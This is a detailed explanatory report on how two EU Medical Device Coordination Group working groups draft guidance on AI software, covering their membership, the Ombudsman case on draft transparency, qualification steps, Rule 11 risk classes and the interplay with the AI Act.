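# The EU Medical Device Coordination Group's working groups on new technologies and on borderline and classification, and how they treat AI software

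## The two working groups and who sits on them

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) is the body in which the medical device authorities of the EU member states agree on how to apply EU device law. Two of its 13 standing working groups have the most influence on the treatment of AI software in health care. The New Technologies group drafts the guidance on medical software. The Borderline and Classification Working Group (the Borderline group here, BCWG in its own documents) works on products whose legal status is in doubt.

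The groups' work affects whether anyone outside the company examines AI software before it goes on sale. Device law covers the software only if it counts as a medical device. In the lowest risk class, the manufacturer can in most cases assess the device itself. In a higher class, it has to bring in an outside organisation, which takes time and money and may end in a refusal. The same company may need an outside assessment for software that reads X-rays but not for software that books X-ray appointments.

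The rules are in Regulation (EU) 2017/745 (the MDR), which covers medical devices in general, and Regulation (EU) 2017/746 (the IVDR), which covers in vitro diagnostic medical devices. These are tests on samples taken from the body, such as blood.

Regulators call the first decision qualification: is the product a medical device at all? An app that counts steps for fitness is not one. An app that its maker sells for detecting an irregular heartbeat is, even if both run on the same watch. The second decision is classification, which puts a device in a risk class. The MDR has classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and the IVDR has classes A to D, with A the lowest. A wheelchair is in class I and a pacemaker in class III. (Most software gets its class under the MDR from a rule of its own, Rule 11.)

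Both decisions start from the intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer states for the product in its labels, instructions and promotional material. A sentence in a sales brochure can therefore change a program's legal status even if the code stays the same. A notified body is an outside organisation that checks devices in the higher classes. A competent authority is the national body that enforces the device rules, such as the Health Products Regulatory Authority in Ireland or the ANSM in France.

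### The MDCG and the two mandates

Article 103 of the MDR set up the MDCG as of 26 November 2017, and the group first met two days later. The European Commission's minutes, *Meeting of the Medical Device Coordination Group* (2018), record that Germany objected to placing the MDCG under the Commission's general rules for expert groups, because it thought the member states should set the agenda. Germany also wanted member states to lead the working groups. Under the *Terms of Reference of the Medical Device Coordination Group*, which were something of a compromise, a Commission official chairs each working group and a member of the group may act as co-chair. A Commission official also chairs the MDCG itself, without a vote. The terms name the Commission's industry department, DG GROW, as chair, but the health department, DG SANTE, has since taken over.

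The working groups report to the MDCG, which endorses their documents. At the first meeting the Commission explained that the MDCG could assign specific tasks to a working group but did not intend to transfer any of its competences. The groups normally decide by consensus. If they vote, each member state has one vote, however many people it has appointed, and a position needs a simple majority of all appointed members, whether present or not. With 27 member states, that means 14 votes in favour.

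A borderline and classification group already existed under the earlier device directives, and an older European Commission description of that system also mentions a working group on new and emerging technologies.

The European Commission's web page *Medical Device Coordination Group Working Groups* summarises the current terms of reference of all 13 groups. The Borderline group assists the MDCG with qualification, that is, deciding whether a product is a medical device, an accessory to one or an in vitro diagnostic device. It also covers products without a medical purpose that the MDR regulates, and the question of which class a device belongs in. Its listed topics include the Helsinki Procedure, through which competent authorities consult one another in writing on disputed products.

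The New Technologies group has a wider and looser brief. It advises on applying new technologies to medical devices, "including software, apps and cybersecurity". It is supposed to identify upcoming issues, consider whether the existing rules are adequate for them, and recommend remedies to the MDCG where they are not. It also works with the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where regulators from around the world try to align their rules.

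AI software falls under both mandates because it is a new technology and disputes about it are usually over qualification or classification. The Commission's summary requires the New Technologies group to work closely with the Borderline group on qualification and classification issues that new technologies raise. The summary of the Borderline group's mandate names only the working group on in vitro diagnostics as a partner. This difference probably matters little in practice, since the same national authorities appoint the members of both groups, but it does suggest that the New Technologies group is expected to act first on software.

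### Members

Only member states appoint members. According to the Commission, working group members serve for three years. The MDCG's own members also serve three-year terms, which member states can renew. Members are officials or experts from the competent authorities, and they may not have financial or other interests in the device industry that could affect their impartiality. Each must file a declaration of interests, which the Commission publishes.

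The terms of reference name five countries outside the EU as observers, namely Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. Their representatives attend and join in the discussion, but they cannot vote or help formulate the group's positions. The European Commission's *Meeting of the Medical Devices Coordination Group (MDCG) with stakeholders* (2023) lists Liechtenstein, Norway and Turkey as the observer countries present at an MDCG meeting in April 2023.

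### Observers from industry, medicine and the public

Stakeholder associations are the other kind of observer, and they too may comment but not vote. In the Helsinki Procedure, the MDCG (2021) uses "Borderline & Classification Working Group" for the members alone and adds "extended" when it means members and observers together.

Associations become observers by answering public calls. EU Monitor's *Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG)*, a copy of the entry in the Commission's Register of Expert Groups as it stood in July 2023, lists three such calls, numbers 195, 237 and 249. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had appointed observers to 11 of the 13 working groups, all of them associations in the EU's Transparency Register that could represent their interests at European level. New Technologies and Borderline both have observers, while the groups on the oversight of notified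 bodies and on market surveillance are closed to them.

The first call, in October 2018, drew 53 applications. The European Commission's *Meeting of the MDCG and Stakeholders* (2019) explains why officials rejected some of them: the applicants were individuals rather than associations, were purely national, had no Transparency Register number, or had not explained what they knew about the group's subject. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that a call for the Nomenclature group had further criteria, including the association's impact at European level and its representatives' proficiency in English. All these requirements are reasonable, but a small patient group will find them harder to meet than a trade federation with an office in Brussels.

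The terms of reference require the Commission to publish the names of each working group's observers in the Register, where the MDCG has the code X03565. The minutes of the April 2023 meeting have a heading for stakeholder associations but no names under it. The minutes of the 14 February 2019 meeting name the 23 associations present, which are grouped below.

| Type | Associations present on 14 February 2019 | Number |
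|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers and other industry | AESGP (self-care products), APPLiA Europe (home appliances), COCIR (medical imaging and health IT), EAAR (authorised representatives), EBE (biopharmaceuticals), EHIMA (hearing aids), EUCOPE (pharmaceuticals), EUROMCONTACT (contact lenses), EUROM VI (medical technology), FIDE (dental products), Medicines for Europe (generic medicines), MedPharmPlast Europe (plastic products), MedTech Europe (devices and diagnostics) | 13 |
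| Clinicians | CED (dentists), CPME (doctors), ESC (cardiologists) | 3 |
| Hospitals | HOPE | 1 |
| Patients and consumers | EPF (patients), BEUC (consumers) | 2 |
| Notified bodies | NB-MED, Team-NB | 2 |
| Standards and nomenclature | CEN-CENELEC, GMDN Agency | 2 |

This list is nearly eight years old and covers a session of the whole MDCG. The Commission was still choosing observers for the working groups at the time, so the table doesn't show which associations sat on either group then or sit on them now. The list leans toward industry, which had 13 of the 23 associations, while patients and consumers had one each. Laboratories, which the terms of reference mention as possible observers, had no association of their own. Software developers had none either, although COCIR's members include makers of imaging and health IT systems.

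Later evidence is consistent with this. MedTech Europe has declared that it is a stakeholder in around 10 MDCG working groups. Since only 11 admit stakeholders, it very likely sits on at least one of the two groups and probably on both. On the clinicians' side, *Participation MDCG Working Groups* (2019), from the BioMed Alliance, a federation of medical societies, reported that the alliance's representatives took part in several groups but did not name the groups. Cost may partly explain the imbalance. The terms of reference provide no pay for anyone and cover travel expenses only for members, so an association has to fund its own attendance.

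### Which documents belong to which group

The European Commission's *MDCG Subgroups / Working Groups, and their guidance and other documents* (2024) is a table that assigns each document to a working group. The version of 6 December 2024 lists four published documents under New Technologies. The central one for AI is MDCG 2019-11, on the qualification and classification of software. The first number in these titles is the year and the second is a running number. The other three cover cybersecurity (MDCG 2019-16), the clinical evaluation of medical device software (MDCG 2020-1) and software that works together with hardware such as a sensor (MDCG 2023-4).

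Two more guidance documents were in preparation at that date, one on the legal status of app providers and one on how the device regulations and the EU's AI Act apply together. Both appeared in 2025. *New MDCG guidance clarifies rules for medical device software*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, dates the first, MDCG 2025-4 on app platforms, to 16 June. In the second, MDCG 2025-6, the MDCG (2025) uses the term medical device artificial intelligence (MDAI) for AI systems with a medical purpose.

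The Borderline group's documents are more general. They include the Helsinki Procedure, the Manual on borderline and classification, which records the decisions that authorities reach under that procedure, the general guidance on classification (MDCG 2021-24), and the guidance on telling devices from medicines (MDCG 2022-5). European Commission minutes from December 2019 say the group was about to send out drafts of both guidance documents for consultation, and the document numbers date the final texts to 2021 and 2022. The group updates the Manual faster. The Commission's table of December 2024 lists version 3, and Van Garsse (2026), in *The BCWG Published Version 5 of the Manual on Borderline and Classification*, reported that the group published version 5 on 22 April 2026.

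The Borderline group handles the classification rules as a whole, and New Technologies interprets them for software. A manufacturer of AI software needs both groups' documents. If the software is an in vitro diagnostic device, the manufacturer also needs the guidance on qualification (MDCG 2024-11) and on the classification rules (MDCG 2020-16) from the working group on in vitro diagnostics.

### What legal weight the documents have

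None of these documents is binding. The European Commission's *Guidance* page, which collects them, describes them as "a common understanding" of how to apply the two regulations in practice. On the front of version 3 of the Manual, the MDCG (2023) explains that the views in it are agreements among the competent authorities in the Borderline group. It adds that national authorities and courts still decide individual cases, and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret EU law with authority.

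Suppose a company sells a symptom-checking app in Ireland as a wellness product, and the Irish authority concludes that it is a medical device. The authority can cite the MDCG's guidance, but its decision has to rest on the regulation. The company can challenge the decision in an Irish court, and that court can refer a question about the meaning of the regulation to the Court of Justice. The answer would apply in every member state. Without such a ruling, an authority in another country could reach a different conclusion about the same app.

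Most companies will never go that far, and for them the guidance carries more weight than its formal status suggests. A manufacturer can depart from it without breaking the law, but then has to persuade regulators whose colleagues may have helped to agree the text. If the device is above the lowest class, the manufacturer has to persuade a notified body as well.

Many of the observers are dissatisfied with this arrangement. Six industry associations (MedTech Europe, AESGP, COCIR, EEAR, EUROM and FIDE) argued for reform in their *Joint discussion paper on Future governance of medical technologies* (2025), complaining among other things of inconsistent and fragmented action. (EEAR appears to be the EAAR of the table.) The medical societies of the BioMed Alliance (2025) want a medical devices division inside an expanded European Medicines Agency, and networks of specialist regulators with clinical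 experience. Team-NB (2026), an association of notified bodies, has proposed a new coordination office to take over the procedural and logistical work now spread across the MDCG, its working groups, the Commission, the medicines agency and the national authorities.

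## How guidance on medical software is drafted

A guidance document begins as an entry on the MDCG's list of planned work. A working group drafts it, other groups and the observers comment, the MDCG endorses the text and the Commission publishes it. In June 2025 three documents from the New Technologies group came out within four days, all of them late. MDCG 2025-4, on app platforms, appeared on 16 June. The revised software guidance followed on 17 June, the date of the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). The MDCG and the EU's AI Board jointly issued the third, the FAQ on the AI Act (the EU's general law on AI), on 19 June.

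### The lists of planned work

Each entry on a planning list lists a working group, the other groups it should consult before the text goes to the MDCG, and usually a target date for endorsement. In its December 2020 list, the MDCG (2020) gave the New Technologies working group two entries. One was a paper on the legal status of app providers, which the MDCG expected to endorse before the end of that year. The other was a document on AI under the MDR and IVDR, which had no target date.

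In March 2023, the MDCG (2023) still listed the app paper, but no longer gave it a date, and had removed the AI document. The lists are explicitly not exhaustive, so work on the AI document may have continued. More likely, it was removed because the Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and guidance on AI made little sense until legislators had settled the text. *MDCG 2024 Planned Guidance Documents Progress Update*, by the regulatory consultancy Casus Consulting, has three entries for New Technologies, all due in the last quarter of 2024.

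| List | Paper on app providers | Guidance on AI | Revision of MDCG 2019-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Due in 2020 | Document on AI under the MDR and IVDR, no date | Not listed |
| March 2023 | No date | Not listed | Not listed |
| 2024 | Due in the fourth quarter of 2024 | FAQ on the AI Act, due in the fourth quarter of 2024, not yet started | Due in the fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Published | 16 June 2025 | 19 June 2025 | 17 June 2025 |

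The app paper was therefore about four and a half years late, and its title had changed by then. Mondaq's *EU confirms app stores and developers are subject to medical device laws* describes it as clarifying the responsibilities of app platform providers. The other two documents were only about six months late, including an FAQ that the group had planned to start and finish within a year. Some guidance is published faster, such as the document on software that works with hardware, which had no target date in March 2023 and was published by the European Commission that October.

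The lists give no reasons for any of this. AgencyIQ's *Guidance Tracker*, a commercial overview of European device guidance, criticizes the annual updates for not acknowledging changed plans or delays. A company waiting for the app paper could learn that the paper was late only by comparing the new list with the old one.

According to the lists, in 2024 New Technologies was to consult the market surveillance group on the app paper, the Borderline group on the revision of MDCG 2019-11, and other groups "as relevant" on the FAQ. The Borderline group was in turn to consult New Technologies on the Manual, although the summary of the Borderline group's mandate doesn't mention this cooperation.

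### A draft of the FAQ on the AI Act

Commission officials told staff of the European Ombudsman (2023) that the competent authorities write the guidance documents collectively, and that an authority's view may change several times before the MDCG endorses the text. The MDCG and its working groups together hold 30 to 40 meetings a year. The Commission circulates the papers through CIRCABC, a file-sharing system for the participants.

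Pharma Deutschland, a German pharmaceutical association, hosts a 16 May 2025 draft of the FAQ, *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR)*, with tracked changes and comments. Only European associations can be observers, so the copy presumably came through one of them. In the draft, officials from the Commission's health department, DG SANTE, marked at least five passages "for agreement" at an upcoming meeting on 22 May. Officials from the digital department, DG CONNECT, also added comments. One agreed to remove a passage about testing from an answer about training data, and another wanted "explainability" instead of "interpretability".

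Observers also influenced the text. DG SANTE noted that it had redrafted the answer on transparency in line with the last meeting and with earlier comments from AESGP, the self-care industry's association. FIDE, which represents the dental industry, had objected that the answer on informed consent conflated a patient's agreement to take part in a clinical investigation with merely telling a person that they are dealing with an AI system, which requires no consent. The rewritten answer separates the two. This was a fair correction and hardly a case of lobbying, but both identifiable observers in the comments are from industry.

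The most important change was that the editors replaced the term medical device software (MDSW) with medical device AI (MDAI) in the May draft. Question 2 had concerned when MDSW is a high-risk AI system, the category with the AI Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. According to a note from the previous meeting, the group wanted a term that also covered accessories and the products in Annex XVI of the MDR, which MDSW does not. Annex XVI products, such as lasers for hair removal, have no medical purpose but resemble medical devices in how they work and in their risks. Read literally, the answer on high-risk AI would have left out the software in such a laser if the editors had kept the old term.

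In the final text, the MDCG kept the broader term and added two rows to the table under the question, one for Annex XVI products and one for devices that a hospital makes for its own use. The hospital-made devices do not meet the table's conditions for high-risk AI because no notified body assesses them, which matters to any hospital that trains software on its own scans. The final answer omits the draft's four-step test, which was due for an update after a discussion on 4 April.

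The MDCG also made a smaller edit to the text on how the AI Act affects a device's risk class. The May draft stated that high-risk status under the AI Act "does not necessarily imply" a higher class under the MDR or IVDR. The MDCG cut "necessarily" from the final version. Under the old wording, someone could have argued that high-risk status sometimes raises the class, although the next sentence of the draft ruled that out.

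The final FAQ also omits the draft's separate question on "safety components", the AI Act's term for parts that fulfil a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The draft described the concept as very similar to software that drives or influences a device, a category that manufacturers already knew from MDCG 2019-11. It also noted that the Commission was preparing guidelines for all sectors that would cover the term. The omission leaves companies whose software only controls hardware without a useful comparison.

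The second point is training data. The draft breaks off in the middle of a sentence about what data a device for a narrow group of patients needs. The final answer drops that sentence and adds a list of patient characteristics that the data should represent, including age, sex, ethnicity and medical condition. It also includes a note that specific guidance on data for medical devices will follow the Commission's general guidelines. In both cases the difficulty was a concept from the AI Act, and the group left it to the Commission.

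### The AI Board as joint endorser

The MDCG was set up to apply device law, so it needed a partner for a document that interprets the AI Act. That partner was the AI Board, where member state representatives coordinate how they apply the act. *AI Office, AI Act and AI Board* (2024), a set of slides that the European AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, presented to the MDCG, reports that the board first met on 10 September 2024 and was already setting up a subgroup on the interplay between the act and the MDR. Unlike the MDCG, the board is chaired by a member state.

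Because both bodies endorsed the FAQ, it has two numbers, AIB 2025-1 and MDCG 2025-6. The joint endorsement has some practical value because a member state may assign enforcement of the AI Act to an authority that has no seat in the MDCG. RAPS's *Euro Convergence* (2025) reported that Nada Alkhayat of DG SANTE told a conference that the Commission and others were urging countries to use the same authorities for both laws. The FAQ still leaves the Commission free to adopt its own guidance on the AI Act.

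Alkhayat also told the conference to expect about 40 questions by the end of the summer, though the date was not fixed. The FAQ came out sooner, with 36 questions according to the law firm King & Spalding. If the meeting of 22 May went ahead as planned, the group then had at most four weeks to settle the open passages and obtain both endorsements.

### The revision of MDCG 2019-11

Pharma Deutschland also hosts a draft revision, dated 22 May 2025, of the MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). The draft's cover already has the date June 2025. Its opening paragraph now uses the new term too, listing MDAI among the software that the guidance covers.

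The 2019 text did not count "simple search" as medical device software. The term meant retrieving records or information, as in a library catalogue. Under one edit in the draft, a search is not simple if it contributes to a medical purpose, and one example is a search that uses natural language processing. Without this limit, a developer could have described a fairly sophisticated diagnostic tool as a search function.

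Commentators disagreed about how much the final revision changed the guidance. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found no substantive changes but several meaningful clarifications, including a scope that includes AI. Casus Consulting (2025), in *MDCG 2019-11 Rev. 1*, called it a fairly significant rewrite, pointing to longer notes, more material on software modules and new examples. The two assessments are compatible because the criteria stayed much the same, while the revision added more examples for manufacturers to compare with their own products.

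### Who gets to see a draft

Officially, the public sees none of this work until the MDCG has endorsed it. An unnamed complainant challenged that practice before the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened case 2132/2022/KR on 19 December 2022, and the European Commission (2023) had to respond. The complainant relied on the MDCG's rules of procedure, which require the Commission to publish all relevant documents unless disclosure would harm a protected public or private interest.

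The Commission's first argument for withholding drafts was that releasing them could create confusion, prolong decisions and expose experts to outside pressure. In *Reply to Comments of the Commission on a request for information*, the complainant called this a blanket exception. EU judges had held that the public is perfectly capable of understanding that a proposal may change, and that an institution must show a specific and foreseeable harm before refusing access.

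At a meeting with the European Ombudsman's staff in September 2023, Commission officials added an argument that was not in the written reply. Article 109 of the MDR protects information that authorities exchange in confidence, and the officials took this to cover the provisional views in a draft. They concluded that the Commission could publish a draft only if every authority that had contributed to it agreed beforehand. No authority had ever objected to publication, but the officials admitted that they had never asked any of them for consent.

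They gave two examples of the harm they feared. The first was guidance on which changes a manufacturer may make to a device that still has a certificate under the old directives. The authorities' views had shifted, so a manufacturer acting on an early draft could have made an expensive mistake. The second was a proposal to move certain products into a different risk class. If a draft had shown that authorities disagreed, companies could have pressed the doubtful authorities to favour their products.

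The complainant answered both points in January 2024, in *Reply to additional comments of the Commission after inspection meeting*, arguing that professionals can tell a draft from a final text. Pressure occurs anyway, the complainant added, and publishing the first version lets outsiders check whether that pressure worked. The complainant also argued that the relevant paragraph of Article 109 covers only information exchanged "on a confidential basis", which cannot mean every exchange between authorities.

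The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission ensures the transparency* closed the case on 23 April 2024 without finding fault. The Commission had promised to publish more of the other meeting papers, such as presentations and background notes, and said it assesses each draft individually. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, accepted this as consistent with the rules. She suggested, much as the complainant had, that the minutes list every relevant background document and give reasons for any that the Commission withholds.

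The Commission has acted on at least part of its promise. Casus Consulting's *MDCG Working Group Q4 2024 Updates* (2024) reported that the Commission had uploaded the agenda, minutes and presentations from the October 2024 meeting. The outcome on drafts is harder to defend, because an individual assessment can only end in the draft being withheld if publication needs a consent that the Commission never seeks. The decision did not settle whether Article 109 requires that consent.

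The argument about pressure is also weak for software guidance, because the trade associations with the most at stake already receive drafts. They may not see every disagreement, since the MDCG also meets without them, but they can object to a sentence while it can still be changed, as FIDE did. Start-ups outside the associations, patients and academics have to wait for the final text or come across a copy like the ones at Pharma Deutschland. The argument about confusion is stronger, because a small developer could have relied on the passage about safety components that the FAQ later dropped. Labelling drafts clearly would prevent most of that confusion, and the Commission could remove officials' names and comments before publishing them.

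### AI guidance now in preparation

Outsiders cannot easily tell what New Technologies is drafting now. Casus Consulting's *Jan 2026 in All Other News* (2026) reported that the latest planning list was still the one from January 2025, although the MDCG had published its meeting dates for 2026. According to Medtech Insight's *Upcoming Medtech Guidance*, the new AI item on that list belonged to a different group, the one that oversees notified bodies, and was a document on how authorities designate those bodies under the AI Act.

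Casus Consulting's *April in All Other News* (2026) summarises the MDCG's minutes for 10 and 11 February 2026. The summary covers technical specifications, the device database and audits, but not AI. The two newest entries in OpenRegulatory's *MDCG guidance, in plain English*, both from November 2026, are about reports by notified bodies and tests for very small groups of patients.

An update of the FAQ is the most likely next step. The MDCG promised to keep developing the answers, and legislators have since reached a deal, in May 2026, on changes to the AI Act. The deal postpones the high-risk requirements for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. It also lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. The group had deferred to the Commission's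 guidelines on which products are high-risk, and these existed in draft by 25 May, according to the consultancy Donawa (2026).

The New Technologies working group may still have reason to wait. MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026) reported that the association had failed to get a sector-specific approach in the AI Act and would now press its case in the revision of the MDR and IVDR. If it succeeds, the working group will have to rewrite the FAQ again.

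## When AI software is a medical device, and in which risk class

MDCG 2019-11, the guidance on medical software, has no separate test for AI. The same questions apply to a neural network that analyses X-rays and a short program that adds up questionnaire answers. The June 2025 revision changed those questions very little. The May 2025 draft keeps the five steps of the 2019 text in the same order.

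### The five qualification steps

1. Is the product software, meaning a set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data? Almost any program passes, and the input can be speech, typed text or an image.
2. Is it an accessory to a device, an Annex XVI product, or software that only drives or influences a hardware device? If so, device law covers it, either on its own or as part of that device, and the remaining questions fall away.
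3. Does it do more with data than store, archive or communicate them, compress them without loss, or run a simple search? If not, it is not a medical device.
4. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients? If not, it is again outside device law.
5. Does it have a medical purpose? If so, it is medical device software (MDSW).

The same order appears in the European Commission's *Is your software a Medical Device?*, an infographic for manufacturers.

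The question about individual patients excludes software for epidemiological studies, medical atlases and general treatment pathways. In one MDCG example, a laboratory program that tracks test volumes and turnaround times is not a device because, although it does more than store data, it does not benefit a particular patient. The MDR's list of medical purposes includes diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting and treating disease, as well as compensating for a disability, but not invoicing, staff planning or fitness tracking.

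The MDCG states that possible harm to patients, including harm from a malfunction, is not a criterion for deciding whether software qualifies as a medical device. For example, a fault in a hospital's appointment software could delay an urgent operation, but that does not make the software a medical device.

Software that passes may fall under either the MDR or the IVDR. If all its data come from in vitro diagnostic devices, the IVDR applies. If the data are mixed, the manufacturer must judge which source contributes more to the result. The draft gives the example of a risk score for hospital patients that uses heart rate, blood pressure and similar readings, and hospitals can add laboratory results. This score falls under the MDR. A program that estimates the risk of Down's syndrome from blood markers and an ultrasound measurement falls under the IVDR, because the blood markers are decisive.

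### What the revision added on AI

The MDCG also added MDAI to the scope, narrowed "simple search", and extended the list of activities that can make software a device. The 2019 list covered processing, analysing, creating or modifying medical information for a medical purpose. The May draft adds interpreting and calculating, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that a model is not a device because it only interprets existing findings.

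The other additions are examples, including AI that outlines tumours on CT scans so that radiotherapy spares surrounding healthy tissue, and an extension that adds dementia detection to an ordinary voice recorder. The extension is a medical device even though the recorder is not. The blog bysyafinay (2025) also lists new examples and clarifications on AI-enabled software among the changes in the published revision.

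None of the draft's examples mentions a chatbot or a large language model, which is surprising for a text from 2025. Developers of such products have to reason from the general steps and from examples about other technologies.

### Rule 11

Rule 11 of the MDR assigns software a risk class based on how people use its output. The examples in the table come from the MDCG's May draft.

| What the software is for | Class | Example |
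|---|---|---|
| Information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Ranking chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA mutation |
| The same, if the decision may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb | Scoring depression from a patient's symptoms |
| The same, if the decision may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health | III | Analysing images to decide on treatment for an acute stroke |
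| Monitoring physiological processes | IIa | Routine readings of vital signs at home |
| Monitoring vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb | Continuous monitoring in intensive care |
| Anything else | I | Turning selected symbols into speech |

The MDCG interprets the rule by asking whether decisions based on wrong information are "reasonably likely" to cause death. This is narrower than the literal wording, which would put a great deal of diagnostic software in class III because a wrong decision about almost any serious disease may kill someone. The MDCG also offers manufacturers a grid adapted from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, for illustration only.

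| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The law firm Bristows pointed out that Rule 11 itself does not use the grid's two concepts, the significance of the information and the state of the patient. These concepts make a large difference to a program's class. Cancer is a critical condition and the wrong drug can be fatal, yet the program that ranks chemotherapy options is only in class IIa because it informs a professional's choice. The stroke program is two classes higher because it makes the diagnosis. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to describe their software as only informing doctors, even if a doctor under time pressure would usually take the first option on the list.

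Other rules of the MDR can also apply, and the strictest one prevails. Under Rule 22, software that treats depression and adjusts the therapy on the basis of its own diagnostic feedback is in class III. The software is in class IIa if a specialist chooses the therapy after seeing its output. Under Rule 15, software for contraception is in class IIb, whereas an app that calculates fertile days to help a user conceive is in class I, even though both could run the same calculation.

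### How much software can stay in class I

Class I is formally the default, but according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the current wording leaves virtually no medical device software (MDSW) in that class. Part of the reason is the MDCG's view that providing information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment is "characteristic of all MDSW". On that view, the part of Rule 11 that starts at class IIa applies to nearly all such software.

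Osborne Clarke, another law firm, reports that many products were placed in a higher class than their makers expected and now need a notified body. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical software, warns that the rule could further weaken Europe's capacity to innovate. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, complains of "systematic up-classification" in its position paper *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026).

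The revision added a class I example, an app that turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty speaking, for instance because of cerebral palsy or aphasia. The user selects the symbols by touch, head movement or eye gaze. The only other class I example in the May draft is the app for conceiving. OpenRegulatory, which sells compliance software, noted that consultants on LinkedIn had hailed the new example as a huge clarification, but said the class I situation had been "a mess" in 2020 to 2022 and still was.

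The critics are right that the speech app example resolves little. It is an easy case because the app compensates for a disability and nobody uses its output to choose a diagnosis or treatment. The draft's app for children with dyslexia, which trains them to recognise written words faster, is a harder case. The MDCG lists it as a medical device but gives no class. The app treats the child directly without informing anyone's decision, so the reasoning behind the speech app example would put it in class I, but the statement about "all MDSW" suggests class IIa.

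### How the device class determines status under the AI Act

The class also determines whether the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply. The MDCG's FAQ explains that medical AI is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the act if it meets two conditions. It must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and the MDR or IVDR must require a notified body to assess it. King & Spalding gives diagnostic software as an example of a device and the AI that powers an insulin pump as an example of a safety component.

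| Type of device | Notified body involved | High-risk conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, if not sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | No | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| MDR class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI product (except non-invasive products in class I) | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, not sterile | No | No |
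| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class B, C or D | Yes | Yes |
| Device that a hospital makes for its own use | No | No |

AI software becomes high-risk under the AI Act if it moves from class I to class IIa, but high-risk status never raises a device's class. The MDCG expects most medical AI to be in class IIa or B and above, so most of it will be high-risk.

The manufacturer must therefore meet extra requirements within the same assessment. The MDCG notes that device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The AI Act adds rules on training data, automatic logs over the product's lifetime, human oversight and protection against attacks such as data poisoning. A single set of technical documentation covers both laws. If software keeps learning after its release, the manufacturer can describe the planned changes in advance. Changes that the notified body checks in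 the first assessment do not trigger a new assessment later.

In the FAQ's section on human oversight, the MDCG limits when a person should be able to stop a device. It says the design of a highly autonomous surgical device should not allow a person to intervene at a critical point if doing so would leave the patient at risk.

The AI Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency duties apply to software of every class, including Class I. Annex III of the act separately lists uses that are high-risk, though for most of them the provider carries out the assessment itself.

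### An invented example: from transcripts to diagnoses

A hypothetical language model that transcribes what the doctor and patient say in a consultation would not be a medical device. It is software, it isn't an accessory and it drives no hardware. It fails the question about data because the MDCG treats speech-to-text as a communication system, which normally serves general purposes. Even if transcription counted as more than communication, the product would fail the last question, since a written record of a conversation has no medical purpose of its own.

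The company therefore needs no notified body, and the product is not high-risk under Article 6(1). The patient could be harmed if the model writes 50 milligrams where the doctor said 15, but that does not affect whether the software qualifies as a medical device. It is harder to say whether a version that writes a summary would qualify, because the model would choose which symptoms to keep. That would depend on whether the company sells it to save typing or to help doctors recognise a disease.

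Now suppose an update adds a list of possible diagnoses under each transcript. The product then combines general medical knowledge with data about one patient to recommend a diagnosis, which fits the MDCG's description of decision support software. It passes the questions about data, individual patients and medical purpose, so it is a medical device. The MDR applies as long as the suggestions are based mainly on the conversation rather than on laboratory results.

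Under Rule 11, the new version is at least in class IIa. If the company limits it to minor skin complaints, it probably stays in that class. If it is used in general practice, some patients will describe the first signs of a stroke or heart attack, and the class could then be anything from IIa to III. The chemotherapy example supports the lower class, and the stroke example supports the higher one. In every case a notified body has to assess the product, so it will also be high-risk under the AI Act.

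The company might try to keep the transcription outside the assessment as a separate module. The MDCG allows manufacturers to combine medical and non-medical modules if they mark the boundaries clearly, but manufacturers cannot exclude from the assessment a function that the medical part needs. The diagnoses depend on the transcript, so the company would have to show how transcription errors affect them.

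### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, enacted this postponement, which had been agreed in May 2026.

Medical devices stay under the AI Act's high-risk rules. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, which includes the MDR and IVDR, but mostly not to those covered by Section B, where the sector's own law is supposed to incorporate them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Parliament wanted to move all the product laws to Section B, but the final text moved only the one on machinery.

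The amendment makes parts of the FAQ obsolete. The MDCG had applied the deadline to each unit, so a unit sold after the deadline had to comply even if the company had sold identical ones for years. The European Union now applies it to the type and model. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. This gives manufacturers an incentive to launch before August 2028 and then change as little as possible, even when their software needs regular improvement.

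The European Union has given the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equivalent protection. Existing notified bodies may assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026. They will need a designation under the AI Act by the end of that period in January 2028, about six months before the requirements apply.

### What the proposed revision of the MDR and IVDR would change

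In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of both device regulations, COM(2025) 1023, which would change Rule 11 and the link to the AI Act. RAPS reported that Nada Alkhayat of DG SANTE said the Rule 11 change aims to match the class more closely to clinical risk and avoid up-classification.

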